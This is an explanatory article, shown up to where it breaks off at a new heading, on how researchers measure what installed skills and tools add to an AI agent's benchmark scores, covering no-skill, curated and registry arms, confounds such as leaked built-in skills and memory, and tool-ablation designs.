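# Measuring what skills and tools add to an AI agent's capability

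## Models, harnesses, tools and skills

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and continues until it finishes or gives up. Developers and safety researchers measure agents with benchmarks, sets of tasks with a fixed way of checking each answer, and usually publish the score under the model's name. But the score also depends on the software around the model, the functions the agent can call and, since late 2025, written instructions that anyone can publish or install. A series of experiments, most from 2026, keeps the model fixed and changes the other parts to measure how much each contributes.

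### The parts of an agent

The *model* is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its internal numbers, called weights, which stay the same throughout a test. A model on its own cannot open a file or send an email.

The *harness* is the program that runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the task, reads the model's output, carries out any action the output requests, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness, and so is OpenAI's Codex. OpenHands is an open-source harness that works with models from many companies. To evaluate "an agent", as Anthropic points out, is to evaluate a harness and a model working together. (Confusingly, evaluators also use the word "harness" for the separate software that hands out benchmark tasks and grades the results.)

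A *tool* is a function the agent can call to act on its environment or read from it, such as writing a file, running a command or searching the web. The harness gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model writes a request, and the harness executes it.

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts or reference files, that an agent can load while working. The only required file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by a procedure in ordinary prose.

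A *registry* is a public collection where an agent or its user can find and install skills written by others. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe the usual routine in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. An author uploads a skill or links to a code repository that holds one, and a user searches the catalogue and installs the skill into the agent's environment. The registry ClawHub also shows download counts, version histories and security scan results.

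### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses the example of an agent asked to fill in a PDF form. When the session starts, the harness searches certain directories for folders containing a SKILL.md file. It copies each skill's name and description into the text the model reads first, and leaves the full instructions on disk. Agent Skills, the project that maintains the format, estimates that each listing takes up 50 to 100 tokens. A token is a fragment of a word, about four characters long, and a model can take in only a limited number of them at once. Because the listings are short, an agent can have dozens of skills installed while using little of that limit.

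The model now has the request and the list. If it judges the PDF skill relevant, it uses a tool to read that skill's SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one, forms.md, which covers form-filling, so the model reads that too. The skill's author put the form instructions in a separate file so that an agent doing other PDF work would not use tokens on them. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts the form's fields. The model can have the script run and get the list of fields without reading the script or the PDF. Anthropic calls this staged loading "progressive disclosure".

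A model may not open a skill that is available to it. Users can usually call up a skill by name, but otherwise most harnesses let the model decide, according to the Agent Skills guide. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) have designed a study of 20,400 trials around that choice. They point out that an agent picks a skill from its name and description before reading the procedure, and may finish the task without loading a relevant skill. A completed task therefore does not prove that the agent used the skill, and one has to check the record of the run. A miss also becomes more likely when a job needs several skills. If it needs four and the agent loads each with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, the agent loads all four only about 13% of the time.

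The same skill may help a model more in one harness than in another. The harness determines which directories to search for skills and which of two skills with the same name takes priority. Many harnesses also cut or summarise the older parts of a conversation when it grows too long. The Agent Skills guide warns that an agent can lose a skill's instructions this way and carry on, doing worse work with no visible error.

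A benchmark run ends with an automatic check. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks for measuring what skills add. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment that starts in the same state every time. After the agent submits its work, a test script examines the result, and the attempt passes only if every check succeeds. For the PDF task, such a script might open the finished form and compare each field with the right value. The agent's closing message does not affect the result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports success, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

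The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that pass. Li and colleagues aim for three attempts at each task, average those, and then average across all tasks so that each task has equal weight. A *percentage point* is the unit for the difference between two percentages. When Li and colleagues gave agents suitable skills, the mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points but a relative increase of 49%. Each condition in such an experiment is an *arm*, and every arm runs on the same tasks. The agent might have no skills in one arm, have skills that a person chose for the task in another, and have to search a large collection of skills itself in a third.

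### Skills and tools

Removing an agent's only means of writing files makes some tasks impossible, however good the model is. If the agent instead loses a skill made of written advice, it can still take every action, but the model has to work out the procedure alone. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making inside it. They say a skill adds conditions for its use, a sequence of steps and a stopping point.

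Skills and tools overlap in practice. A skill that contains a script gives the agent something very like a new tool, and an agent normally needs a tool to read a skill. Companies also use skills where they would once have built tools. *@skills* (2026) counts 138 skills in the official collection from Amazon's cloud division and 92 in Google's. It says skills appeal to service providers because a provider can reach every agent that can run commands by shipping one command-line program and one skill explaining it. Still, most public skills are just text. Of the 767,430 skills that Li and colleagues could download in full, 59.9% consisted of a single file, and the median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens, or perhaps 900 words.

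A single pass rate combines the effects of the model, the harness and whatever else the agent was given. Li and colleagues criticize earlier agent benchmarks for reporting only this combined number. In their own tests, even with no task skills installed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 51.5% of attempts in OpenHands but 46.8% in Codex. Some of that gap may be chance, but a league table listing only "GPT-5.5" would not show it.

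### Where skills came from and how many there are

Agents stored procedures for reuse before the current format existed. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, built a library of programs it had written. Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md folder in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December. Competing products adopted it, and Codex now supports it alongside Claude Code.

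The number of skills grew very fast, from about 37,000 in Li and colleagues' January 2026 snapshot to 2,014,000 in a new one that spring. The larger figure adds together 234,896 skills found directly on the code-hosting site GitHub, 1,773,213 from marketplaces and 5,891 from partners. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each of those groups, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. That must happen often, because SkillsMP, one of the largest marketplaces, is an index of public skill files on GitHub, as *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) explains.

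Each later count comes from a single registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) covers ClawHub, a registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, through the first half of the year. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for November.

| Date (2026) | Collection | Skills | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | ClawHub | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| June | ClawHub | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
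| June | SkillsMP | 1,640,440 | *Skills Are Not Islands* |
| November | ClawHub | over 85,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| November | SkillsMP | over 4 million | Chen and colleagues |

New listings on the ClawHub registry peaked in March and had dropped to a fraction of that by May, while the SkillsMP registry more than doubled in size between June and November.

It is unclear how many of these skills anyone would want. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched only GitHub repositories with more than three stars (user bookmarks) and some recent activity, and found 296,051 candidate skill files up to late April. Only 0.52% of the downloaded records in the June snapshot of SkillsMP were identical to another record, so exact copies explain little of the total. Skills that are similar but not identical may be far more common. Lee and colleagues cite a study of one marketplace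 in which 46.3% of listings shared a name with another listing, though skills with the same name can contain quite different procedures.

Counting skill files does not show whether any of them help. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Narahara C., 2026) reports that some registries have started to make listing or signing a skill depend on a test with and without it.

### Whose capability?

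Suppose the agent fails the PDF task with no skills installed and passes once it has the PDF skill. Anthropic's descriptions of skills differ on whether the second test measured an ability the skill added or one the model already had. The 2025 article presents the PDF skill as a way to give Claude, its model, new abilities. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) instead describes agents that already have intelligence and capabilities but sometimes lack the expertise for real work. On that description, the test without the skill failed to bring out an ability the model had.

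Whether the model or the skill deserves the credit depends on the skill. If the folder contains a script that does nearly the whole job, a much weaker model could pass by running it, and most of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the script. If the folder holds a page of advice, the model still has to turn that advice into a correctly completed form, and plenty of models might fail to do so. In SkillsBench, the same skills added between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points depending on the model and harness, which is evidence against giving the skill all the credit. The model doesn't deserve all of it either, because the same weights failed the task without the folder.

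This hardly matters to most users, who want the form filled in. It matters a good deal to anyone assessing a model before release, particularly when a malicious user might want the task done. The assessor can test the model only with the skills available at the time. If users install new skills a week later, an agent that failed a dangerous task in testing might complete it, even though the model's weights haven't changed. A low score without skills is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay incapable of the task. If the model is tested with an expert's skill, a high score may overstate what an ordinary user would get from a search through four million files.

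## The three-arm design and what must stay fixed

To measure what skills add, an experimenter can run one agent on the same tasks in three arms: a no-skill arm, a curated arm with skills that a person chose, and a registry arm in which the agent has to search for skills. If everything else stays fixed, which takes most of the work to ensure, any differences between the three scores come from the skills or from chance.

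### Holding everything else still

Every arm uses the same version of the model and the same version of the harness. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also requires every arm to have the same prompt, which mentions no skill, the same input files, the same tools in the same versions, and the same limits on time, tokens and rounds. The settings that control randomness in the model's output stay the same, as does the marker, the program that checks the work. Each run starts in a freshly reset environment. If a network fault or server crash ends a run, the experimenters repeat or flag it and do not count it against the model.

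Some of the conditions that must stay fixed are easy to change by accident. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) gave an agent the same illustrated skill through two loading methods. The agent looked at an average of 0.8 figures per task when it had to open the files with an ordinary read command, and 7.9 when a dedicated loading function delivered the figures along with the text. An experimenter who switched loading methods between arms would also be measuring the effect of that switch.

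The limits on time and tokens matter because reading a skill uses some of both, and the skill may send the agent down a longer route. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model in the Codex harness that passed all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three runs with them. Under equal limits, it is fair to count those timeouts against the skills, since the extra time came from using them. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of these experiments, Zhang (2026) points out that a skill changes both what the agent knows and how much computation it uses. A plain comparison with and without the skill measures both effects together, so it can't show whether the extra computation would have helped as much without the skill. Zhang cites a web-browsing study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from such additions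 often vanished once the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed-down view of each page.

The marker can also favour one arm. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, a paper from NVIDIA, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) average six measures of each run. One depends partly on whether the agent read the skill's SKILL.md, and an agent without the skill cannot earn that credit however well it does the job. The average gain over 947 paired cases is 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting only the two measures of whether the agent got the right result, the gain is 0.180, which is the better number for a question about capability.

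### The contrasts

The three scores, each a percentage, are N (no-skill), C (curated) and R (registry). In a made-up example, an agent scores 30 with no skills, 50 with skills a person chose and 36 when it has to search for skills itself.

| Quantity | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Curated gain | C − N | 20 points |
| Registry gain | R − N | 6 points |
| Discovery loss | C − R | 14 points |
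| Share of the curated gain retained | (R − N) / (C − N) | 30% |
| Normalised curated gain | (C − N) / (100 − N) | 28.6% |
| Normalised registry gain | (R − N) / (100 − N) | 8.6% |

The curated gain always equals the registry gain plus the discovery loss. In the example, curated skills add 20 points to this agent's score, but it loses 14 of those points when nobody picks the skills for it.

The name "discovery loss" is slightly too narrow, because the 14 points cover everything that goes wrong when the agent chooses the skills instead of the person. The agent may never search, it may pick a bad skill over a good one, or the collection may hold nothing as good as what the person had. The loss reflects finding and choosing alone only if the experimenter puts the curated skills into the collection. It can also be negative if the agent finds something better than the person did.

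The share retained is easy to understand but can mislead when the curated gain is small. If the curated gain is 20 points, a one-point change in the registry score moves the share by 5 percentage points. If the gain is 2 points, the same change moves it by 50, and if the gain is zero, the share is undefined. A report should always give the curated gain alongside the share.

Normalised gain is the fraction of the points missing from an agent's starting score that the agent recovers, which helps when comparing agents that start from different scores. It comes from physics teaching, where Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare courses. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) tabulates leaderboard scores from SkillsBench. With each model running in its maker's own harness, skills raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.0% to 60.8% and GPT-5.5 from 46.8% to 66.5%. Gemini's plain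 gain is larger, at 24.8 points against 19.7, but the normalised gains are close, at 38.8% and 37.0%, because Gemini started lower.

Normalised gain makes the same loss look larger when the agent starts from a higher score. An agent that drops from 90 to 80 has a normalised gain of −100%, while one that drops from 30 to 20 has −14%. The formula also assumes that a score of 100 is possible, which is false if some tasks are broken. Dong and colleagues report the plain gain alongside the normalised gain, which seems the right practice.

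### Counting every run

An agent may leave even a curated skill unopened, and dropping the runs where that happens can make a useless skill look effective. Zhang shows this with an invented case in which the skill has no effect and every run has an even chance of passing. The agent happens to open the skill in exactly the runs that go on to pass, so the pass rate among those runs is 100%. Independent runs in the no-skill arm pass 50% of the time, so the comparison shows a gain of 50 points.

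Real agents won't be that extreme, but an agent might well open a skill after an early mistake, or only once it has understood the task, and either pattern would bias the result. The gains in the table above therefore have to include every run in the arm, with the share of runs that opened a skill reported next to them.

Calculated this way, the gain is the effect of making the skill available, including any effect of having its name and description in the prompt. Those may matter even if the agent never opens the skill. *The Regression Tax* (2026) reports cases where an agent passed a task without skills but failed it when skills were available, although it never opened one. Each condition ran only once per task, though, so some of those failures could be due to chance.

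### No tools and no skills are different baselines

When a paper compares its system with "the model alone", that baseline may or may not include tools. *XSkill* (2026) reports both versions for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a benchmark of visual problems. The model scored 20.91% without tools and 25.35% with them. The full system, which has tools plus stored skills and notes from past attempts, scored 30.49%. That is 9.6 points higher than the model without tools, but only 5.1 points higher once the tools' contribution is excluded.

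The effects of skills and tools can also get mixed up within one experiment. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tested agents on investment tasks and list tools among the things they held fixed. But their no-skill arm also lacked the specialised finance functions, such as the one that computes an optimal portfolio. Average scores rose from 0.366 to 0.528 with curated skills, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the written advice from that of the portfolio solver. The breakdown by task hints that the solver mattered more. The gain was 27.8 points in portfolio construction, where the package supplies working code for heavy calculations, and 5.4 points in the analysis of company accounts. On one accounting task, where both arms already had the query function they needed, there was no gain.

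Bek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also raise the opposite worry, that giving a no-skill agent the same solvers would confound the measured effect. Whether the no-skill arm should have the solver depends on what one wants to measure. If the solver is a script inside the skill folder, giving it to the no-skill arm gives that arm part of the skill, while withholding it measures the effect of the whole skill, including the script. Measuring what the written advice adds to an agent that has the solver anyway requires giving the solver to both arms.

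Answering both questions takes four arms: neither tools nor skills, tools only, skills only, and both. In another invented example, the arms score 10, 30, 12 and 50, in that order. The skill adds 20 points to an agent that has tools and 2 points to an agent that doesn't. The difference between those gains, 18 points, is the *interaction*, which appears only when the agent has both. An experimenter who ran just the first and last arms would find a gain of 40 points but couldn't tell how much came from the tools, the skill or the interaction.

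The skills-only arm is awkward to build. An agent normally needs a tool to open a skill, so the experimenter has to paste the text into the prompt, and any scripts in the folder become dead weight. That may be one reason why no published study seems to have run all four arms on the same tasks. Bek and colleagues name the design and leave it to future work. Others cover one side of the square:

- *LH-Bench* (2026) took away the written skill and held tool access constant, in three harnesses but with only seven pairs of runs.
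- *EvoTER* (2026) did the reverse with a robot agent, removing groups of tools while the skill library stayed frozen.
- *SciVisAgentSkills* (2026) calls skills and the different ways of connecting tools independent design choices, and then doesn't vary the tool connections.

A crossed design is feasible. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools on translating mathematics into the language of the proof checker Lean, though it had no skills to vary.

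The missing arms matter because a skill's value may depend on the agent's tools. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on hacking puzzles, with the same model and tools but different amounts of written guidance. The pass rate rose from 77.8% with almost no guidance to 86.7% with the most, a difference that could easily be chance. They suspect that tools with precise, immediate feedback give the agent information it would otherwise get from a skill. If so, a skill would add less to an agent with good tools, the opposite of the invented example. But they acknowledge that a baseline of 77.8% also leaves little room to improve. They propose an experiment that crosses the quality of tool feedback with the presence of skills, but have not yet run it.

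### SkillBuffBench

SkillBuffBench is the most complete protocol so far. Besides the three skill conditions, it varies the harness, the model and the agent's memory, and it runs every combination.

Crossing models with harnesses, which means running each model in every harness, helps separate their effects. Many studies run each model only in its maker's own harness, as *The Regression Tax* did, so a difference between two rows of results could come from either the model or the harness. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* has already crossed three models with three harnesses on 87 tasks. The same skills raised the pass rate in all nine pairings, by 4.60 to 19.54 points. Dong and colleagues plan to use four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Ginkley) and eleven models: two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and five open-weight models (ones anyone can download)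 from Chinese companies.

Harnesses come with different built-in tools, so Dong and colleagues list the permitted tools and versions for each task. Every harness must provide equivalents, and they disable any tool that only one harness has. Otherwise, a harness with rich built-in tools would seem to benefit less from skills because it needed them less. Similarly, a run can connect only to the model's provider and any outside service listed for the task, such as a database of crystal structures.

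Memory is a separate factor because it can also supply the agent with know-how. Claude Code loads a project file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and keeps notes that the agent wrote for itself, while Codex and OpenCode load a file called AGENTS.md. An agent that solved a task yesterday may have saved a procedure that works like a skill. In the no-skill arm, that would raise the unaided score and shrink the measured gain from curated skills. Repeated runs would also no longer be independent, since the agent could read notes from its first attempt during the second.

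Each skill condition runs once with memory off and once with it on. With memory off, every run gets a new temporary workspace and a new session, and shares no history, cache or memory with any other run. If a harness can't switch its memory off, the run starts with an empty memory. The main results come from these isolated runs. With memory on, the agent may draw on its earlier successes, so these runs would show whether a skill still helps an agent that remembers doing the job.

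The design needs 288 runs per model (4 harnesses × 3 skill conditions × 2 memory settings × 4 tasks × 3 repeats), or 3,168 runs for all eleven models. The November 2026 version of the paper has no results, because the runs were still under way.

When results come, they will rest on four tasks: measuring how oxygen moves through an oxide, identifying a crystal from its X-ray pattern, ranking candidate regulators of a gene, and measuring clusters of cells in 3D microscope images. Repeating these tasks won't make them representative of research, let alone of work in general. The experts who contributed the tasks also supplied the skills, and the text of those skills is private, so outsiders can't check whether they follow the rule that a skill must not contain a task's answer. Ginkley is a product of BraneMatrix, the corresponding author's company. The third skill condition involves searching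 a library that is already installed, which is easier than searching an open registry with millions of entries.

### When the no-skill arm has skills in it

An arm labelled "no skills" may still contain some. The maintainers of SkillsBench extracted the opening prompts of 190 runs in the OpenHands harness, and Zhang and Long examined the records. OpenHands comes with 48 skills of its own. These appeared in 155 of the 184 with-skill prompts, ahead of the one to seven skills meant for the task, and in 4 of the 6 no-skill prompts. Six no-skill prompts are too few to estimate how often this happened.

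How much harm this does depends on the comparison. Kevin and colleagues deliberately put unrelated skills into both arms. They argue that an empty workspace inflates the gain, because adding the target skill then changes two things: the agent gets the skill's content, and it now has a skill to find. The direction of the bias is uncertain, since unrelated skills could also distract the agent and lower its unaided score. By their reasoning, the 48 built-in skills would do little damage to a comparison within OpenHands if every run in both arms had them. But in 29 of the with-skill runs the agent saw only the task's own skills, so even runs within the same arm had different treatments.

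Comparisons between harnesses are harder to interpret. For three models tested in both settings, curated skills raised scores by an average of 20.9 points in the makers' harnesses and 15.3 in OpenHands. The built-in skills might explain the difference, either by helping the no-skill agent or by making the useful skill harder to find in a list of fifty. Zhang and Long decline to draw that conclusion, and the scores support their caution, because only GPT-5.5 scored higher in OpenHands without curated skills. The other two models scored slightly lower there.

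The maintainers audited 2,333 runs and flagged 58 for odd skill loading or for skills leaking into the no-skill arm. Zhang and Long recommend saving the exact set of skills shown in each run and keeping unrelated skills the same in every arm. Dong and colleagues plan to log which skills each run was offered, which would expose such leaks. Bek and colleagues switched off the built-in skills and memory of the Hermes harness in their second set of runs.

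### Uninstalling a skill or forbidding it

*Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) created its no-skill arm by leaving the skill installed and telling the agent not to use it. Deleting the skill would be the obvious method, but the study tested whether an outsider could reconstruct a company's secret skill by watching its agent work, and an outsider can't delete files from the company's server.

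A ban has several problems as a baseline for measuring capability. The skill's name and description normally stay in the prompt, where they can still give the agent a hint. The agent may also disobey. And the ban adds text that the other arm doesn't get. In this case, that text included a notice of an experimental condition, a warning that opening a skill would count as a failure "even if the task succeeds", and an instruction to work only inside the current directory. The skill-enabled run received just the task. An agent that reads the extra text may become more cautious in ways unrelated to the skill.

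These errors bias the result in opposite directions. A leftover hint or an agent that ignores the ban raises the baseline and makes the skill look less useful, while a ban that makes the agent too cautious lowers the baseline and makes the skill look more useful. Geng and colleagues had no arm with the skill uninstalled, so the size of the net error is unknown. Running the same tasks with the skill banned and with it uninstalled would measure the error directly.

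Banning a skill leaves its description in place in both arms, so a ban comes closer than deletion to isolating what the agent gains by opening the skill and reading the instructions. To measure the curated gain, which is the effect of having the skill at all, the experimenter should uninstall the skill and check that it is gone from the prompt.

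## What removing a tool measures

Uninstalling a skill takes away written know-how, while removing a tool often takes away both an action and the information it returns. For example, a file viewer opens a file and returns its contents, and a browser tool follows a link and returns the new page. If the pass rate drops without the tool, the agent may have needed the action, the information or both.

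In an *ablation*, researchers remove one part of a system, keep the rest fixed, and attribute any drop in score to that part. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing alone with agents that could also use a set of 158 tools. With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 7.4% to 20.5% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 30.2% to 35.3%. The tools added 13.1 points for one model and 5.1 for the other, but comparing scores with and without them doesn't show why the gains differ. Both models are old now, but the same difficulty arises with new ones.

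### A tool that is also the agent's only view

Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, found a way to separate the action from the information. Their agent answers questions about data by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. It works through a "semantic layer", a catalogue of business terms that hides the real names of the tables and columns. One tool lists the business terms, another, the translator, turns a structured request in those terms into SQL, and a third runs the agent's final query.

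A query works only if it uses the real names, and the prompt forbids the agent from looking them up in the database's catalogue. The agent can therefore find them only in the SQL that the translator returns. In practice, it calls the translator several times, takes the names from the output and writes the final query itself.

Khoeurn and colleagues ran several arms on 332 questions, three times each. Three of the arms matter most:

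- **A**, the full agent.
- **C**, the ablated agent, which has no translator and nothing in its place. The prompt asks it to guess the real names from the business terms. (This C has nothing to do with the curated score in the earlier formulas.)
- **S**, the matched substitute. A read-only lookup replaces the translator. The agent names a business term and gets back its table and column, but the lookup never composes any SQL.

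If each letter also stands for that arm's success rate, subtracting S and adding it back gives

A − C = (A − S) + (S − C)

The left side, A − C, is the ordinary ablation effect. A − S compares two agents that have the same information, only one of which has the translator, so it measures what the translating adds. S − C compares two agents without a translator, only one of which can look up the names, so it measures what the information adds. The equation holds for any value of S, even a random number, so the two terms measure these effects only if the lookup gives the agent the same information as the translator did.

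On the 197 questions that use BigQuery, Google's cloud database, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.8% as the full agent, 58.2% without the translator, and 83.1% with the lookup. The information raised the score by 24.9 points, and the translating itself lowered it by 18.3. Removing the translator removes both effects, so it measures only the net difference of 6.6 points. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and repeat runs of the same arm differed by almost as much. An engineer who saw only that comparison would conclude that the translator hardly matters.

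The table shows all eight settings. Success rates are in percent, differences are in percentage points, and some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model and database | A | S | C | A − C | A − S | S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite renamed | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
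| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 | 9.6 | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5 | 64.2 | 51.6 | +7.9 | −4.7 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite renamed | 47.4 | 60.7 | 14.8 | +32.6 | −13.3 | +45.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | 15.6 | 20.7 | 16.8 | −1.2 | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite renamed | 10.4 | 17.8 | 6.2 | +4.2 | −7.4 | +11.6 |

The ablation effect ranges from slightly negative to 56.8 points. The value of translating is negative in all eight rows, and significantly so in six.

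The "renamed" rows come from a control experiment. In these public databases the real names resemble the business terms (the term albumId refers to a column called AlbumId), and a model may also have seen the databases in training. Either would let the ablated agent guess the names. Khoeurn and colleagues therefore copied the 30 SQLite databases and replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code such as c_06e4c, leaving the data and the business terms unchanged. Gemini's success rate without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. The remaining successes came from sample queries in the documentation, which contained the new codes. On the 24 questions where the documentation revealed no codes, the ablated agent failed all 72 attempts.

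The full agent and the agent with the lookup each lost only about one point from the renaming. The translator did the same work as before, yet its ablation effect rose from 3.2 points to 56.8. The ablation had mostly measured how easily Gemini could guess the names. The same pattern appears with Qwen3.5-27B on BigQuery without any renaming. Qwen is much worse than Gemini at guessing the names there, so the translator's ablation effect is five times as large for Qwen.

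### Whether the substitute matched

Khoeurn and colleagues used the logs to check how closely the translator and lookup matched. For each run, they counted the database columns named in everything the agent had read before its final query, excluding query results, and calculated what share of the columns needed for the correct answer were among them. With Gemini on SQLite, the agent saw an average of 19.7 columns in both arms, including 90% of the needed ones with the translator and 92% with the lookup. On BigQuery, it saw an average of 13.6 columns with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup, including 92% and 95% of the needed ones.

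The match is close on average, but in 35 of 411 paired BigQuery runs, the agent with the translator saw fewer of the needed columns than the agent with the lookup, often because a translator call had failed. Without those pairs, the loss with the translator falls from 16.1 points to 13.3 on the questions where the check was possible. The method counts names on the screen, whether or not the model understood them. Nobody ran it for the renamed databases or for the Qwen models on SQLite.

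The lookup also differs from the translator in other ways, and is probably easier to use. Because S appears in both parts of the equation with opposite signs, if ease of use alone raises S by five points, the translating looks five points worse than it is and the information looks five points more valuable. So A − S is best read as the effect of having to work through this particular translator, including its quirks.

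Several of these quirks appear in the logs. On SQLite, Gemini sometimes garbled its calls to the translator, and excluding those runs reduces the loss from 8.4 points to about 5.3. On BigQuery, the agent with the lookup solved 41.7 questions per run that the full agent failed, while the reverse happened 5.7 times. In 11.0 of those 41.7 cases, the full agent had asked for a quantity that the translator could not compile. In another 25.7, the translator had returned working SQL, but the agent wrote its own query and got it wrong. Gemini's final query reused the translator's output on only about 10 of the 197 questions. A better translator might well help, and Khoeurn and colleagues limit their negative finding to this tool and configuration.

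Bad instructions do not seem to be the cause. When the researchers cut the detailed guidance and worked examples from both prompts, the full agent dropped from 80.0% to 76.0% on SQLite, while the agent with the lookup stayed at 88.4%. Two of the four researchers also work for DAQUV, the company behind the agent, so the result counts against a central part of their own product.

Khoeurn and colleagues still consider plain ablation valid. A − C correctly measures how much a configuration depends on the whole package, action and information together. Someone who plans to delete the translator without replacing it needs that measurement. The error comes from using this number to decide which part to keep. On the renamed databases, the ablation makes the translator look indispensable, and a team that kept it for that reason would pass up a lookup that scores 8.4 points higher. On the original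 SQLite databases, the lookup also used about 40% fewer prompt tokens.

The extra arm is worth running only when a tool returns information that the agent can't get another way. Some systems allow an even more direct test. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) studies an agent that can archive text from its crowded context and fetch it back later. One arm removes the archiving operation, another removes the dashboard that lists what the context contains, and two others only reword or restyle the interface. Removing either part hurt more than changing the presentation did. The operation alone was not enough, because without the dashboard the agent archived too much and fetched back far less.

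### A tool that returns nothing useful

The opposite substitution keeps the tool call and blanks out the result. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Tools All We Need?*, using school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant details. They compared four conditions: ordinary step-by-step reasoning, reasoning in a tool-calling format without tools, a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and a working calculator. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model by current standards, scored 90.7%, 86.8%, 48.8% and 76.6%, in that order, so it did 14.1 points worse with the working calculator than with ordinary reasoning. They attribute a loss of 4.0 points to the format, a further loss of 37.9 to calling a tool, and a gain of 27.8 to real calculation.

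The net loss is reliable, but the two large components are less certain. A dummy calculator can hurt performance in ways a working one would not, for instance if the model keeps calling it or builds on an empty answer. Any such harm inflates both the estimated harm of the calling process and the estimated benefit of real calculation by the same amount. The loss also depends heavily on the task. On questions that required finding facts in several passages, the same model lost only 0.6 points with tools.

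### Problems solved with and without tools

An agent's average score can stay the same while it starts solving some problems and stops solving others. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at which problems were solved. It studies Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images and can write and run code, for instance to crop a picture or do a calculation. In one example, an agent asked to identify the material of a glove in a photo of street food wrote code that merely displayed the original photo again, then answered. A model without tools got the answer right on its first try.

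Guo and colleagues compared each agent with two alternatives. One was the same agent with a prompt that forbade code. The other was a separate model trained on examples from the same pool, with the tool steps rewritten as plain reasoning. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

The range of 4% to 7% understates the share of successes the agents lose without tools, because the overlap includes any problem that either alternative solves, and one of the alternatives uses a different model. In a stricter count based on the paper's figures for each benchmark, the same agent with code forbidden solved about 85% of DeepEyesV2's problems and 91% of Thyme's.

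The overlap also varies widely by task. On a test of reading text in images, only 0.7% of DeepEyesV2's successes were on problems that neither alternative solved. The figure was 25.7% on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, and 18.5% on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning. With code forbidden, DeepEyesV2 missed 46.5% of the TreeBench problems it had solved with tools, so much of the overlap there comes from the separate model.

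Overlap can also be high even when tools do a good deal of damage, because it doesn't count the problems a model solves only without them. Among the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it alone was right on 9.3%, and only the version without code was right on 9.4%. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model doesn't always answer a hard question the same way. Still, tool use brought DeepEyesV2 no net gain on those questions.

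Guo and colleagues then edited finished runs to see whether writing the code or reading its output mattered more. On questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 with code forbidden agreed with its normal runs, right or wrong, 83.3% of the time. Agreement was 85.8% when the researchers deleted the code and kept its output, and 90.8% when they kept the code and blanked the output. For this agent, writing the code seems to have mattered more than reading the output. For Thyme, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

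Forbidding tools during a test can't show what they contributed during training. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a visual agent that gradually stopped using its zoom tool in training. An otherwise identical agent that never had the tool finished at 58.1%, 1.1 points lower. If this small gap is real, early practice with the tool improved the model's reasoning even when it didn't use the tool.

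### Scoring each call

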